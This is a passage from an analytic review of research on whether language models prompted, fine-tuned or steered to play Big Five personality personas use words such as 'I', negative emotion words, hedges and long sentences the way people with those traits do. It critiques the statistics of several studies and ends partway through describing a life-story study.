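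The remaining methods can leave the trait out of the prompt altogether. In fine-tuning, researchers train the model further on examples of the personality they want. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 dialogues for the high and low version of each trait, from a collection called BIG5-CHAT. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. They then subtracted the original weights from the new ones and called the difference a personality vector, which they could merge into a model in any amount:

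new weights = original weights + α × personality vector

Setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0.5 moves the original model halfway there, and 2 moves it twice as far as fine-tuning did. Researchers can also add the vector to a related model, such as a Korean version of the original.

Steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a text, without changing its weights. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They recorded its activations as it answered other questions in character, and used regression to find the direction in which the activations moved as a trait score rose. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations changed which statements the model chose to describe itself, but had limited influence on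 open-ended writing. When the multiple was too large, the model produced gibberish.

Fine-tuning, merging and steering make it less likely that a marker merely echoes the prompt, but the data behind these methods can still shape the marker. The BIG5-CHAT dialogues are synthetic, so a model trained on them may pick up the stylistic patterns of whatever generated them. Frising and Balcells's directions depend on how Llama represents fictional characters.

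A model's good score on a personality questionnaire is also poor evidence about its word use. When Sun and colleagues used prompts to set all five personality traits, the intended levels correlated .83 on average with questionnaire scores, but only .29 with features of the text.

### Three tests

One test is whether a marker changes in the same direction in a model as it does in people. For example, neurotic people use "I" more than calm people do, so a model should use "I" more in its neurotic version than in its calm one. A single marker has an even chance of passing this test by luck. If a study checks 20 independent markers, about ten will pass by luck, and 15 or more would be fairly convincing, since that would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Word categories overlap, so in real studies somewhat more markers have to pass for the result to be as convincing.

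The marker's effect should also be of **similar size** in the model and in people. A model that uses "I" twice as often when neurotic passes the first test but exaggerates the effect. To compare the sizes, researchers have to put the human and model results on the same scale.

A marker should be specific, meaning that it changes with its own trait and not with every trait. The text generator PERSONAGE failed this test because its rules called for more positive content in extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, open and emotionally stable speakers. Each rule is defensible by itself, but together they mostly distinguish pleasant speakers from unpleasant ones. A language model could fail in the same way if it responded to every personality instruction by making the character nicer or nastier.

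Few human markers are specific to one trait, so the right standard is the human pattern across all five traits. For example, neurotic people use more negative emotion words, but so do disorganized and quarrelsome people. A model would match people well if it used more of these words when neurotic, disorganized or quarrelsome, but not if its use rose just as much when introverted or incurious.

To check specificity, a study must measure every marker in every version of the model. A study that looks only at the intended trait will miss unintended changes in other traits. *Controlling User Perceptions of Linguistic Style* (2011), for example, tested a later version of PERSONAGE that learned its settings from ratings, but judges scored each utterance only on the two traits it was supposed to show.

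### Why comparing extremes makes links look stronger

Persona studies usually leave out the middle of the range, where most people score. This makes the correlation larger even if the model copies people exactly.

Suppose a word rate correlates .10 with a trait in people. Someone two standard deviations above average on the trait is expected to be 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 standard deviations above average in word use. Someone two below is expected to be 0.2 below, so the gap is about 0.4 standard deviations. The formula for converting a gap between two equal groups into a correlation gives

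r = 0.4 / √(0.4² + 4) = .20

The correlation has doubled with no exaggeration at all. The table repeats the calculation for other human correlations and other distances from the average.

| Correlation across all people | Groups 1 SD above and below average | Groups 2 SD above and below | Groups 3 SD above and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | .05 | .10 | .15 |
| .10 | .10 | .20 | .29 |
| .20 | .20 | .38 | .52 |

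Nobody knows which column applies. "You are an extraverted person" does not specify how extraverted, and "very" could mean the top tenth of the population or the top thousandth. But if a persona study finds a correlation of .50 for a marker whose human correlation is .10, the two versions would have to represent people nearly six standard deviations above and below average to match the human pattern. There are practically no such people, so the model would be exaggerating the marker whatever the prompt meant.

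The 2011 PERSONAGE study shows how much extreme targets can matter. Its targets for each trait clustered near 1 or 7 on a seven-point scale, with some random scatter. Across all 20 utterances for extraversion, the target correlated .80 with the average rating from 24 judges. The correlation was only .01 within the ten introverted utterances and .05 within the ten extraverted ones. Mairesse and Walker found the high correlations surprising compared with the .05 to .15 usually found in human language, and suggested that their controlled experiment made the markers easier to detect. The extreme targets and the averaging over judges would also have raised the correlations. The correlations within each group of ten are very imprecise, but they provide no evidence that judges could detect anything finer than high or low.

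Correlations can also mislead if a model's texts are more alike than people's. If the "I" rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points among people, a gap of 0.4 standard deviations is 0.8 points. Suppose a model reproduces this gap exactly, but its texts within each version have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. The gap is then 1.6 standard deviations and the correlation is .62, so the model appears to exaggerate the human difference six-fold. Studies should therefore report the difference in percentage points as well as the correlation.

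A better design would give the model trait scores drawn from the human distribution, so that most versions were near average. Molchanova and colleagues generated texts this way, using questionnaire answers from about a million people to set the distribution, but left the analysis for later work. The method works only if the model can write as someone moderately neurotic, which their other results put in doubt.

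### Other ways the comparison can go wrong

A thousand texts from one model are not like texts from a thousand people. They come from the same weights, and often from the same prompt. Suppose a study uses ten wordings of an instruction and generates 100 texts from each, and the wording accounts for 10% of the variation in a word rate. For estimating the average rate across all possible wordings, those 1,000 texts carry about as much information as

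1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.10) = 92

independent ones. Generating more texts from the same ten prompts would barely help, and even a perfect estimate would describe only that model.

Mairesse and Walker dealt with a similar problem in 2011. Their 24 judges gave 480 ratings for each trait, but of only 20 utterances, so Mairesse and Walker averaged the ratings for each utterance and used a sample size of 20. With that sample size, a correlation had to reach .44 to be significant, rather than the .09 needed with 480 independent ratings. The correlation for openness was .41, slightly too low to be significant.

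A prompt that names the trait can inflate word counts, because the model may repeat the prompt's words. Suppose the instruction calls the writer "anxious" and the model uses that word twice in a 300-word text that otherwise contains six negative emotion words. The rate of such words rises from 2% to about 2.7%, an increase of a third. Researchers can leave the prompt's own words out of the count, or concentrate on words that the prompt is unlikely to supply, such as "I" and "the".

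The task often differs too. Sun and colleagues asked their models, "Tell me about yourself in 300 words." Most of the human evidence comes from Facebook posts, blogs and essays, where people seldom set out to describe their own personality. Any self-description needs a lot of "I", which could leave less room for neuroticism to increase its use. The prompt also invites the model to state its trait directly, in sentences like "I worry about everything", so emotion words may correlate more strongly with the trait than they would in a post about a weekend.

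The writing task affects both how often people use a word and how strongly that word is linked to a trait. Comparing only the differences between high and low versions removes the effect on word rates but not the effect on the link. In people, for instance, saying "I" more often is linked to distress when they talk about personal matters but not in impersonal tasks. A fair comparison would therefore give the model the same instructions as the human writers, such as the students' instructions to write for 20 minutes about whatever came to mind, and ask for texts of about the same length.

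## Do the same words mark the same traits in text from models?

Some words mark the same traits in text from models as in text from people. A language model writing as a neurotic person seems to use "I" and negative emotion words more often, as neurotic people do. There is much less evidence on hedging and sentence length. Text from models also shows links that are absent from people's writing. For example, models use "I" more when writing as introverts than as extraverts. Most of the evidence comes from a few models that companies have since replaced, and two of the most relevant studies report results whose plus or minus signs appear to be wrong.

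### Stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PersonaLLM*, made the first direct comparison with human writing, using the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A one-sentence persona instruction assigned all five traits at once, with one word from each of five pairs:

- extroverted or introverted
- agreeable or antagonistic
- conscientious or unconscientious
- neurotic or emotionally stable
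- open or closed to experience

These pairs give 32 combinations, and each model played ten personas for each combination, 320 in total. As each persona, the model filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and then wrote an 800-word personal story, with instructions not to mention the persona's traits.

Every combination of assigned traits appears equally often, so the traits are unrelated, unlike traits in people. As long as the analysis uses the assigned traits, a marker of one trait therefore can't be mistaken for a marker of another.

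For human writing, Jiang and colleagues used 2,467 student essays from the collection that Pennebaker and King began. They ran LIWC-22 on the essays and the stories and correlated 81 categories with each trait, which was scored as high or low. They then counted how many of the markers that were significant in the essays were also significant in the stories.

| Trait | Significant markers in the essays | Shared by GPT-3.5 | Shared by GPT-4 |
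|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| Agreeableness | 23 | 16 | 13 |
| Conscientiousness | 31 | 1 | 11 |
| Neuroticism | 27 | 7 | 15 |
| Openness | 36 | 2 | 17 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is closer to people than GPT-3.5 is. Overall, GPT-4 shares 66 of the 135 markers with people and GPT-3.5 shares 42, but GPT-3.5 shares more markers of extraversion and agreeableness. Those are also the traits on which the instructions changed GPT-3.5's questionnaire answers most. Its high and low personas differed by 7.8 standard deviations in extraversion and 5.9 in agreeableness, but by only 2.9 in openness, 1.8 in neuroticism and 1.6 in conscientiousness. For GPT-4, all five gaps were between 4.2 and 6.3. GPT-3.5 may therefore have responded only weakly to the instructions for the other three traits, rather than expressing those traits in the wrong words.

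It is hard to say whether sharing half of the markers is a good result. With 2,467 essays, a correlation of .04 is significant, so some of the human markers are very weak. For each trait, about four of the 81 categories would reach significance even if none had a real link to it. With 320 stories, a correlation has to reach about .11 to be significant. The test would miss a true correlation of .10 more often than not, so a model's stories may contain markers that were not counted.

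Some overlap would also arise by chance. If an instruction changed half of the 81 categories for reasons unrelated to how people write, about half of the human markers would be among them, and about a quarter of the human markers would also have the same sign as in people. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many categories changed in each model, or whether a shared marker had to have the same sign. Under this assumption, sharing 15 of 27 markers for neuroticism is clearly better than chance if the signs had to match, but about what chance would produce if they didn't.

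Several individual markers are the same in text from both models and in the essays. Neuroticism goes with more anxiety words, more words about mental health and a more negative tone. Extraversion goes with a more positive tone and more words about belonging, such as "we" and "us". Agreeableness goes with fewer words about conflict, and openness goes with more words about curiosity, such as "wonder".

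Some markers differ between the models' text and the students' essays. In both models, conscientious personas used more achievement words, such as "better" and "best", but the essays show no significant link between conscientiousness and these words. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce a stereotype of the conscientious person as a striver. Neurotic personas in GPT-3.5 used fewer sadness words, whereas neurotic students and GPT-4's neurotic personas used more.

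Many stories also broke the rule against mentioning personality. Words such as "introvert" and "neurotic" appeared in 97% of GPT-3.5's stories and 32% of GPT-4's. Jiang and colleagues excluded such stories when they chose texts for human judges, but they do not mention excluding them from the word counts. One extra word in 800 adds 0.125 percentage points, which hardly matters for a common word such as "I" but increases the count by half for a category that makes up 0.25% of the text. The results for rare categories are therefore less trustworthy in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-4.

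The tasks also differed, since the students wrote down whatever came to mind while the models composed stories with a plot. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues warn against treating the students' essays as an absolute standard.

### "I", hedging and sentence length in the stories

The 81 categories are mostly psychological and leave out pronouns and words per sentence. Jiang and colleagues report some of the omitted measures in an appendix, which correlates word rates with each persona's questionnaire score rather than with its assigned trait. A dash in the table means they give no figure, so the correlation could be zero or unreported.

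| Marker and trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Direction in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" and neuroticism | – | .36 | Positive |
| "We" and neuroticism | – | −.28 | Negative |
| Negative emotion words and neuroticism | .26 | .59 (printed as −.59) | Positive |
| Negative emotion words and agreeableness | −.66 | – | Negative |
| Tentative words and neuroticism | .18 | – | Positive but very weak |
| Long words and openness | – | .29 | Positive |
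| Words per sentence and openness | – | .26 | Positive but weak |

The minus sign for GPT-4's negative emotion words is almost certainly a misprint. It appears in a sentence that describes neurotic personas as expressing more negative emotion, and the main analysis gives a positive sign for both anxiety words and negative tone.

All seven links are in the same direction as in people. Their sizes can't be compared directly with those of human correlations, because the personas represent only the two ends of each trait. The list is also selective, since the appendix highlights significant results.

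Using questionnaire scores causes a further problem, mainly for GPT-3.5, because its scores follow some assigned traits less closely. Converting the gaps between high and low personas into correlations between the assigned trait and the score gives values above .90 for every trait in GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, the correlation is only about .68 for neuroticism and .62 for conscientiousness. Assigned conscientiousness accounts for 38% of the variation in GPT-3.5's conscientiousness score, and much of the rest probably comes from the other four assigned traits.

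This may explain why GPT-3.5's conscientiousness score correlates −.39 with negative emotion words, as one would expect from human writing, even though its assigned conscientiousness shares only one marker with the essays. If antagonistic personas both rated themselves as careless and wrote more angrily, the correlation would be due to agreeableness. The same could be true of the link between tentative words and neuroticism.

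A more general reason to prefer the assigned trait comes from *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026), which gave 25 models a questionnaire designed around what models do and found that their answers did not predict their behaviour.

The appendix also shows that in GPT-4's stories, extraverts used "we" more and introverts used "I" more. The result for "we" matches people, but the result for "I" does not. In human writing, "I" is unrelated to extraversion, and in recorded conversation extraverts use it more. The stories' subject matter may explain the pattern. In the published examples, an extraverted persona helps a band set up for a concert, while an introverted one sits alone in a quiet apartment, with no companions to include in a "we".

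The other departure involves Llama 2, an older open model that Jiang and colleagues tested in less detail. Its use of positive emotion words correlated at .43 to .50 with extraversion, agreeableness and openness, and at −.47 with neuroticism. In people, these words have almost no link with openness or neuroticism. Llama 2 seems to have written more cheerfully for any desirable trait, which would fail the test of specificity. However, its questionnaire scores for different traits may also overlap, and its stories were so repetitive that Jiang and colleagues did not show them to judges.

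### Could readers recognize the personas?

Five people judged each of 32 stories by GPT-4, each written for a different combination of traits. When they didn't know that a model had written the stories, individual judges were right about extraversion 68% of the time and agreeableness 51% of the time, with the other traits close to 50%. A majority vote of the five judges was right 84% of the time for extraversion and 69% for agreeableness. With only 32 stories, the 95% intervals for the majority votes are wide, at about 68% to 93% for extraversion and 51% to 82% for agreeableness.

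Chance accuracy here may be below 50%. Judges used a five-point scale, on which 4 and 5 counted as high, 1 and 2 as low, and 3 as neutral. If neutral answers counted as errors, random answers would be right 40% of the time. That would help explain why the judges' ratings still correlated with the personas' questionnaire scores on every trait: .64 for extraversion, .33 for agreeableness, .26 for conscientiousness, .23 for neuroticism and .22 for openness.

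Knowing that the writer was a model made judges less accurate. The correlation for extraversion fell to .42, and the one for openness was no longer significant. The texts were the same, so the judges must have read them differently, perhaps because they doubted that a model has a personality.

Extraversion is also the easiest trait to judge from human writing, but the stories made it especially easy. The search for trait names could not catch paraphrases, such as one narrator's self-description as someone "who thrives in the company of others". Another story, by a persona closed to experience, describes a neighbour as "an extrovert" and contrasts her with the narrator. A reader doesn't need pronouns or emotion words to interpret sentences like these, so the judges' success is weak evidence that style conveyed personality.

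### Four kinds of conversation

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, tested personas in dialogue. They assigned one trait at a time, high or low, using a list of adjectives. High neuroticism, for example, was "anxious, moody, insecure, self-conscious, vulnerable, easily stressed". The persona then talked to a second agent without an assigned personality, in four settings:

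- **Ice-breaking:** the persona answers three casual questions, such as what it likes to do in its free time.
- **Negotiation:** the persona is a buyer who wants a refund, and the other agent is a seller who wants a bad review removed.
- **Survival:** the two agents start with opposite rankings of five artworks and must agree on which to save from a museum fire.
- **Empathy:** the persona comforts someone who, for instance, has failed an exam again.

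The table shows the lowest and highest of the four settings' averages. The figures are percentages of all words, except for words per sentence. "High" and "low" are Han and colleagues' labels.

| Measure and trait | Version labelled high | Version labelled low |
|---|---|---|
| "I", neuroticism | 5.1 to 5.2 | 8.6 to 9.2 |
| Negative emotion, neuroticism | 2.5 in all four | 4.1 to 4.3 |
| Negative emotion, conscientiousness | 2.9 to 3.0 | 3.6 to 3.9 |
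| Tentative words, conscientiousness | 1.3 in all four | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Words per sentence, openness | 15.7 to 18.0 | 14.0 to 14.7 |
| Words per sentence, extraversion | 15.5 to 17.6 | 14.0 to 14.5 |

Taken literally, the first two rows mean that neurotic personas said "I" less and used fewer negative emotion words than calm ones. Han and colleagues describe this as the human pattern, citing the meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues. But the meta-analysis lists emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism, so its results mean that neurotic people say "I" more and use more negative emotion words.

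Most likely, these rows are also coded as emotional stability, so "high" means calm. The model's markers would then match people's. It would be strange for a persona told to be anxious and moody to sound less negative than a relaxed one, and Han and colleagues report elsewhere that neurotic agents had a more negative emotional tone. Yet their prompts define high neuroticism as anxious, and they don't mention reversing the scale. Anyone who flips the labels does so because the result looks wrong otherwise, so these rows can't count as independent confirmation that the markers carry over to text from models.

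Han and colleagues list longer sentences as a human marker of both openness and extraversion, but the meta-analysis measured total word count, not words per sentence. In the student essays, sentence length had a weak link with openness and none with extraversion, so only the openness row agrees with the little human evidence there is. Han and colleagues also count the lower pronoun use of conscientious personas as a match, although the average correlation between pronoun use and self-reported conscientiousness is .00.

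The result for tentative words would be valuable if the figures are sound. The conscientious personas hedged less, which matches the real marker rather than readers' stereotype that conscientious people hedge more. Han and colleagues do not report tentative words for extraversion, the trait most strongly linked to hedging in people. They report each word category only for the traits it is supposed to mark, so we cannot check whether the use of "I" also changed with, say, agreeableness.

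The figures themselves are open to doubt because they are more regular than real dialogues would produce. In the version labelled high, the rate of "I" stays within 0.1 points whether the persona is describing its hobbies or ranking artworks, whereas people's use of "I" varies several-fold between occasions. Positive emotion words made up 10.3% or 10.4% of agreeable personas' words in every setting, although the negotiations scored as unpleasant in tone and the ice-breaking as cheerful on a separate measure. For both conscientiousness and agreeableness, the rate of swear words is exactly 0.0 in the high version and 1.0 in the low version in all four settings. Undescribed averaging or rescaling may have produced these numbers.

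Han and colleagues do not name the model, report the number of dialogues or give standard deviations, so readers cannot convert the differences into correlations. The rates at which the agents reached agreement are all multiples of 10%, which would fit ten dialogues per condition.

A trained personality classifier and a language model acting as a psychologist also scored the conversations, and both mostly recovered the assigned traits. Unlike the word counts, these scores varied by setting. The language model's scores differed more clearly between high and low personas in the ice-breaking and survival settings than in negotiation and empathy.

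### Scoring many words at once

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues scored posts that models had written, using a program built on human Facebook language to predict people's traits from their words. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 and covers 18 models, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*. The researchers conclude that a model's style of response can mimic different human personality traits.

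An advantage of this method is that the weights come from people, so researchers do not have to choose the markers. But it tests all the words together, not each one separately. Suppose a predictor gives 100 words equal weight, and a model's neurotic version shifts 60 of them in the human direction and 40 in the opposite direction by the same amount. The predicted neuroticism would rise as much as if 20 words had shifted correctly and the other 80 had not changed, even though 40 had shifted the wrong way. A predictor trained on Facebook posts may also respond to words like "depressed", which a persona instruction can suggest directly. A high score would show that the model's posts resemble those of neurotic people overall, but not that the model uses "I" or hedges as they do.

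In their study of personality vectors, Sun and colleagues scored each trait by picking five LIWC categories, rescaling each category's rate to run from 0 to 1, and averaging the five. Their neuroticism score combines the sadness, discrepancy, tentative, certainty and prosocial categories. It leaves out both "I" and the overall negative emotion category.

The correlations below are between a trait's strength in the prompt and the combined word score, for prompts that used adjectives to set all five traits together. The three models date from 2024.

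| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .25 | .29 | .21 |
| Conscientiousness | .27 | .46 | .08 |
| Extraversion | .54 | .37 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .21 | .43 | .30 |
| Neuroticism | .17 | .27 | .10 |

Every correlation is positive, but most are far below the correlations for the models' questionnaire answers, which averaged .83 to .88. Neuroticism has the lowest or second-lowest correlation in each model. GPT-4o did no better than the two much smaller models, so a more capable model does not necessarily express the traits more clearly in these words.

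Part of the weakness may come from the scoring formula. As printed, it averages the five rates without reversing any of them, yet some of the categories should fall as the trait rises. The agreeableness score includes negative emotion words, which agreeable people use less, and the extraversion score includes tentative words, which extraverts use less. Suppose a model copies people, so that four of the rescaled rates for agreeableness rise by 0.2 and negative emotion falls by 0.2. The combined score changes by

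(4 × 0.2 − 0.2) / 5 = 0.12

instead of the 0.20 it would change by if the formula reversed negative emotion. A model that wrongly used *more* negative emotion words when agreeable would get a better score than one that behaved like people. Unless Sun and colleagues reversed these categories without mentioning it, their results are poor evidence about whether any single marker carries over.

### From model text to patients' speech

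If models connect words with psychological states as people do, a program trained only on model text should also work on human text. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, tried this with depression. That is not a Big Five trait, but it is closely related to neuroticism. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Nine models answered mental health questionnaires as randomly generated people, with assigned backgrounds, Big Five levels and symptoms, and explained each answer in Italian.
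2. A program extracted 16 features from each persona's explanations.
3. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, learned to predict the questionnaire score from the features.
4. The researchers applied the trained predictors, unchanged, to transcripts of speech by 63 people with a diagnosis of depression and 52 without one.

Eight of the 16 features measure whether an emotion such as sadness or joy is more common than in a random set of words. The other eight describe a network in which words are joined if they are grammatically connected or synonymous. None of the 16 is a LIWC category or a count of "I". In the networks built from the more depressed personas' text, a few central words tended to be linked to many words that had few other links. De Duro and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign of rumination.

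The human test used two predictors trained on text from Mistral Small 3.2, a model from June 2025. Each predictor was based on a different depression questionnaire.

| Questionnaire behind the predictor | Chance that a random patient scores higher than a random control | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 70% | 62% |
| DASS-21, depression scale | 78% | 68% |

Both predictors beat the baseline, which is 50% (chance) in the first column and 55% (the accuracy of calling everyone depressed) in the second. So Mistral Small's text about depression has something in common with how depressed people speak, even though the model was explaining questionnaire answers.

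It is less clear what they have in common. Some of the network features count words and the links between them, so they increase with text length, and patients may have spoken for longer or shorter than the others. The result may also depend on the model. A predictor trained on text from Qwen3 4B did well on that model's own questionnaire explanations but did not reliably separate diaries by depressed and healthy personas, so De Duro and colleagues used only Mistral Small in the human test. Because the predictors combine emotion words with sentence structure, their success does not show that any particular emotion word is a marker in both kinds of text.

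### The four main markers

Negative emotion words are the best-supported marker because the result appears in more than one model and in an analysis of assigned traits. The evidence for "I" comes mainly from GPT-4 as it was in June 2023. No result in the table comes from a model known to date from 2026, so current models could behave differently.

| Marker | Direction in people | Direction in models | Quality of the evidence |
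|---|---|---|---|
| "I" rate | Rises with neuroticism; unrelated to extraversion in writing | Rises with neuroticism in GPT-4; also higher in GPT-4's introverts | Fair for neuroticism in one model. The dialogues of Han and colleagues agree only if their labels are reversed. |
| Negative emotion words | Rise with neuroticism; fall with agreeableness and conscientiousness | Rise with neuroticism in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; fall with agreeableness in GPT-3.5 | Good for direction, though the instruction may supply some of the words. Weaker for conscientiousness. |
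| Tentative words | Fall with extraversion and slightly with conscientiousness; barely related to neuroticism | Rise with neuroticism in GPT-3.5; fall with conscientiousness in an unnamed model | Poor. No separate result for extraversion, the main human link. |
| Words per sentence | Rise slightly with openness; no clear link with other traits | Rise with openness in GPT-4 and an unnamed model; rise with extraversion in the unnamed model | Poor, partly because the human evidence is itself so limited. |

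## Are the markers stronger and more stereotyped in model text?

Most of the markers researchers have measured are stronger in model text than in human text, even after allowing for the studies' extreme personas. For example, GPT-4's neurotic and calm personas differed about three times as much in their use of negative emotion words as the most and least neurotic people probably would. It is less clear whether models write the way readers expect people to write, because the few markers that could settle the question give conflicting evidence.

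### How large are the links?

Personas sit at the two ends of a trait, which by itself raises correlations. The questionnaire that Jiang and colleagues used limits how extreme their personas could be, since scores can only run from 1 to 5. Human data in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* give neuroticism a standard deviation of 0.88 points on this scale. The two ends are therefore 4 / 0.88 = 4.55 standard deviations apart. "I" correlates .09 with neuroticism in people, so people at opposite ends should differ in their "I" rate by about

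0.09 × 4.55 = 0.41 standard deviations

For two equal groups, that gap corresponds to a correlation of .20. The correlation in GPT-4's stories was .36.

The table repeats this calculation for other markers. The last column uses observers' ratings instead of self-reports and assumes that the two have the same spread. Both expected values are inferred from the meta-analysis and the human questionnaire data and are not published results.

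| Marker and trait | Model | Correlation in stories | Most expected from self-reports | Most expected from observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", neuroticism | GPT-4 | .36 | .20 | .48 |
| "We", neuroticism | GPT-4 | −.28 | −.11 | −.05 |
| Negative emotion, neuroticism | GPT-4 | .59 | .24 | .36 |
| Negative emotion, neuroticism | GPT-3.5 | .26 | .24 | .36 |
| Negative emotion, agreeableness | GPT-3.5 | −.66 | −.22 | −.63 |
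| Tentative words, neuroticism | GPT-3.5 | .18 | .07 | .00 |
| Long words, openness | GPT-4 | .29 | .26 | .21 |

Five of the seven links are clearly stronger than expected from people's self-reports, and the other two are about the expected size. The largest exaggeration is in negative emotion words, where GPT-3.5's antagonistic and agreeable personas differed by about 1.8 standard deviations, about four times the 0.44 expected from people.

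These figures probably make the exaggeration look somewhat larger than it is, because Jiang and colleagues highlight significant correlations, many of the human texts are much shorter than an 800-word story, and a model's stories may resemble each other more than people's do.

The percentages that Han and colleagues report for their dialogues can't be converted into correlations, but one difference is too large to match what is found between people. Positive emotion words made up about 10.3% of agreeable personas' words and 4.6% of disagreeable personas' words. People at opposite ends of agreeableness should differ by about half a standard deviation in their use of these words. For 5.7 points to be half a standard deviation, people's rates would need a standard deviation of more than 11 points, which is higher than either average. However, these are the same suspiciously regular figures discussed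 earlier.

Other published contrasts are even harder to convert. Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, used word categories to distinguish two GPT-3.5 personas with 98.5% accuracy, but the personas had opposite levels of all five traits.

Serapio-García and colleagues offer a direct human baseline, though for many words combined. In posts by four models, including GPT-4o, questionnaire scores correlated .67 on average with personality as predicted from the text. The figure for people is .38. The prompts set traits at nine levels from "extremely low" to "extremely high", so some of the difference comes from the wider range. If the spread of trait scores is k times the human spread, a correlation of r becomes

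kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

Nine levels spaced evenly from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of 1.29, which is 1.66 times the human average of 0.78. That wider spread would raise a correlation of .38 to .56. The actual spread was probably narrower, because only a fifth of the prompts targeted each trait. Extreme prompts therefore seem to explain only part of the difference, unless the models' scores bunched at the ends of the scale.

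### Do models write as readers expect?

Observers' ratings are linked to word use much more strongly than self-reports are, so a model that has learned readers' expectations would produce exaggerated markers. But exaggeration could have other causes, so a better test uses word categories for which self-reports and observers' ratings disagree. Han and colleagues report four such categories, three for conscientiousness and one for openness.

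| Word category and trait | Correlation with self-reports | Correlation with observers' ratings | Personas high in the trait | Personas low in the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words, conscientiousness | −.05 | .11 | 1.3% | 1.7% to 1.8% |
| Words about thinking, conscientiousness | −.03 | .12 | 15.8% to 16.1% | 13.9% to 14.8% |
| Pronouns, conscientiousness | .00 | −.12 | 18.0% to 18.2% | 20.3% to 20.8% |
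| Words about leisure, openness | −.03 | .11 | 1.1% to 1.2% | 1.0% |

The conscientious personas hedged less, as conscientious writers do. They also used more words about thinking and fewer pronouns, and the open personas used very slightly more words about leisure. Han and colleagues count all four as matches with human findings, but the last three match only observers' ratings, which reflect what readers expect. Four categories from one unnamed model are too little evidence to show whether the markers are more stereotyped in model text.

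The stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also inconclusive. GPT-3.5's link between negative emotion words and agreeableness is almost exactly as strong as observers' ratings predict. But GPT-4's link between "we" and neuroticism and GPT-3.5's link between tentative words and neuroticism are both stronger than either self-reports or observers' ratings predict. GPT-4's introverts also used "I" more than its extraverts did, although "I" is almost unrelated to extraversion in both kinds of human report.

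Jiang and colleagues gave achievement words as an example of a stereotype, but the models may have reproduced a real link to conscientiousness that the student essays happened not to show. In the supplement to *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, achievement words correlate .06 with self-reported conscientiousness and .07 with observers' ratings of it.

There is better evidence of stereotyping in what calm personas write about. When Serapio-García and colleagues told Flan-PaLM 540B, an older Google model, to be extremely low in neuroticism, its most frequent words included "happy", "relaxing", "wonderful" and "enjoy". Words like "vacation", "church" and "team" distinguished calm Facebook users, and people's use of positive emotion words is almost unrelated to their neuroticism. The model seems to have treated calmness as happiness, although the comparison is imperfect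 because the model's list shows frequent words and the Facebook list shows distinctive ones. When told to be extremely low in openness, the model also wrote posts that expressed conservative political views.

A stronger test would use the markers whose correlations with self-reports and observers' ratings differ most. Long words correlate .02 with self-reported conscientiousness and .16 with observers' ratings of it, while "I" correlates −.02 and −.16 with the same two measures. Swearing correlates .02 with self-reported extraversion and .16 with observers' ratings of it. None of these persona studies reports any of the three.

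### Personalities that are too tidy

Models also simplify personality when they answer questionnaires. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play real people with known Big Five profiles. Its scores closely matched theirs, but its answers to different questions about the same trait were more consistent than theirs, and the five traits were more distinct. A real person may be talkative but dislike parties, and someone who worries a lot is often disorganized too. GPT-4 apparently reproduced less of this inconsistency within traits and overlap between them. Its role-playing also became less reliable as the roles grew more complex.

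Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories*, found a different distortion when they didn't specify any traits. They compared 111 Italian students with two sets of 150 questionnaires filled in by GPT-4 Turbo, one as an unspecified student and the other as students with a given age, sex, field of study, housing and job. The model's answers varied less than the students' in both sets. Adding personal details increased the variety, but the correlations between traits then barely resembled the students' (.08, compared with .37 without the details). Each comparison rests on only ten pairs of traits, so the drop from .37 to .08 could be chance, and the lack of variety is the firmer result.

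A 2026 study by Wubuli and colleagues, described in Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, found a similar pattern in moral judgement. The researchers compared 404 people's judgements of moral dilemmas with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, and estimated how much each judgement depended on consequences, on moral norms and on a preference for doing nothing. People high in "dark" traits such as narcissism and psychopathy gave less weight to norms. Models playing such people did too, but their sensitivity to norms was close to zero, unlike that of anyone in the human sample.

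The models also responded in much the same way whether they were playing a narcissist, a psychopath, a sadist or a manipulator, even when the prompt explained the differences. They did not clearly distinguish the benevolent traits either. These are not Big Five traits, and the study did not count words. Still, the models' responses shifted in the right direction but too far, and with little distinction between similar traits. Word markers that followed the same pattern would be caricatures.

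### Life stories from real people's profiles

Most persona studies can't compare a model's text with text by the people it imitates, because those people don't exist. Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, used the profiles of 290 real people, most of whom had also recorded conversations. Their traits came from HEXACO, a six-trait model that adds honesty-humility to the list and has emotionality in place of neuroticism. The procedure had three steps:

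1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers to a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and nine other scales into a description of about 1,000 words. It also received biographical facts from the person's conversations and a note on their appearance.
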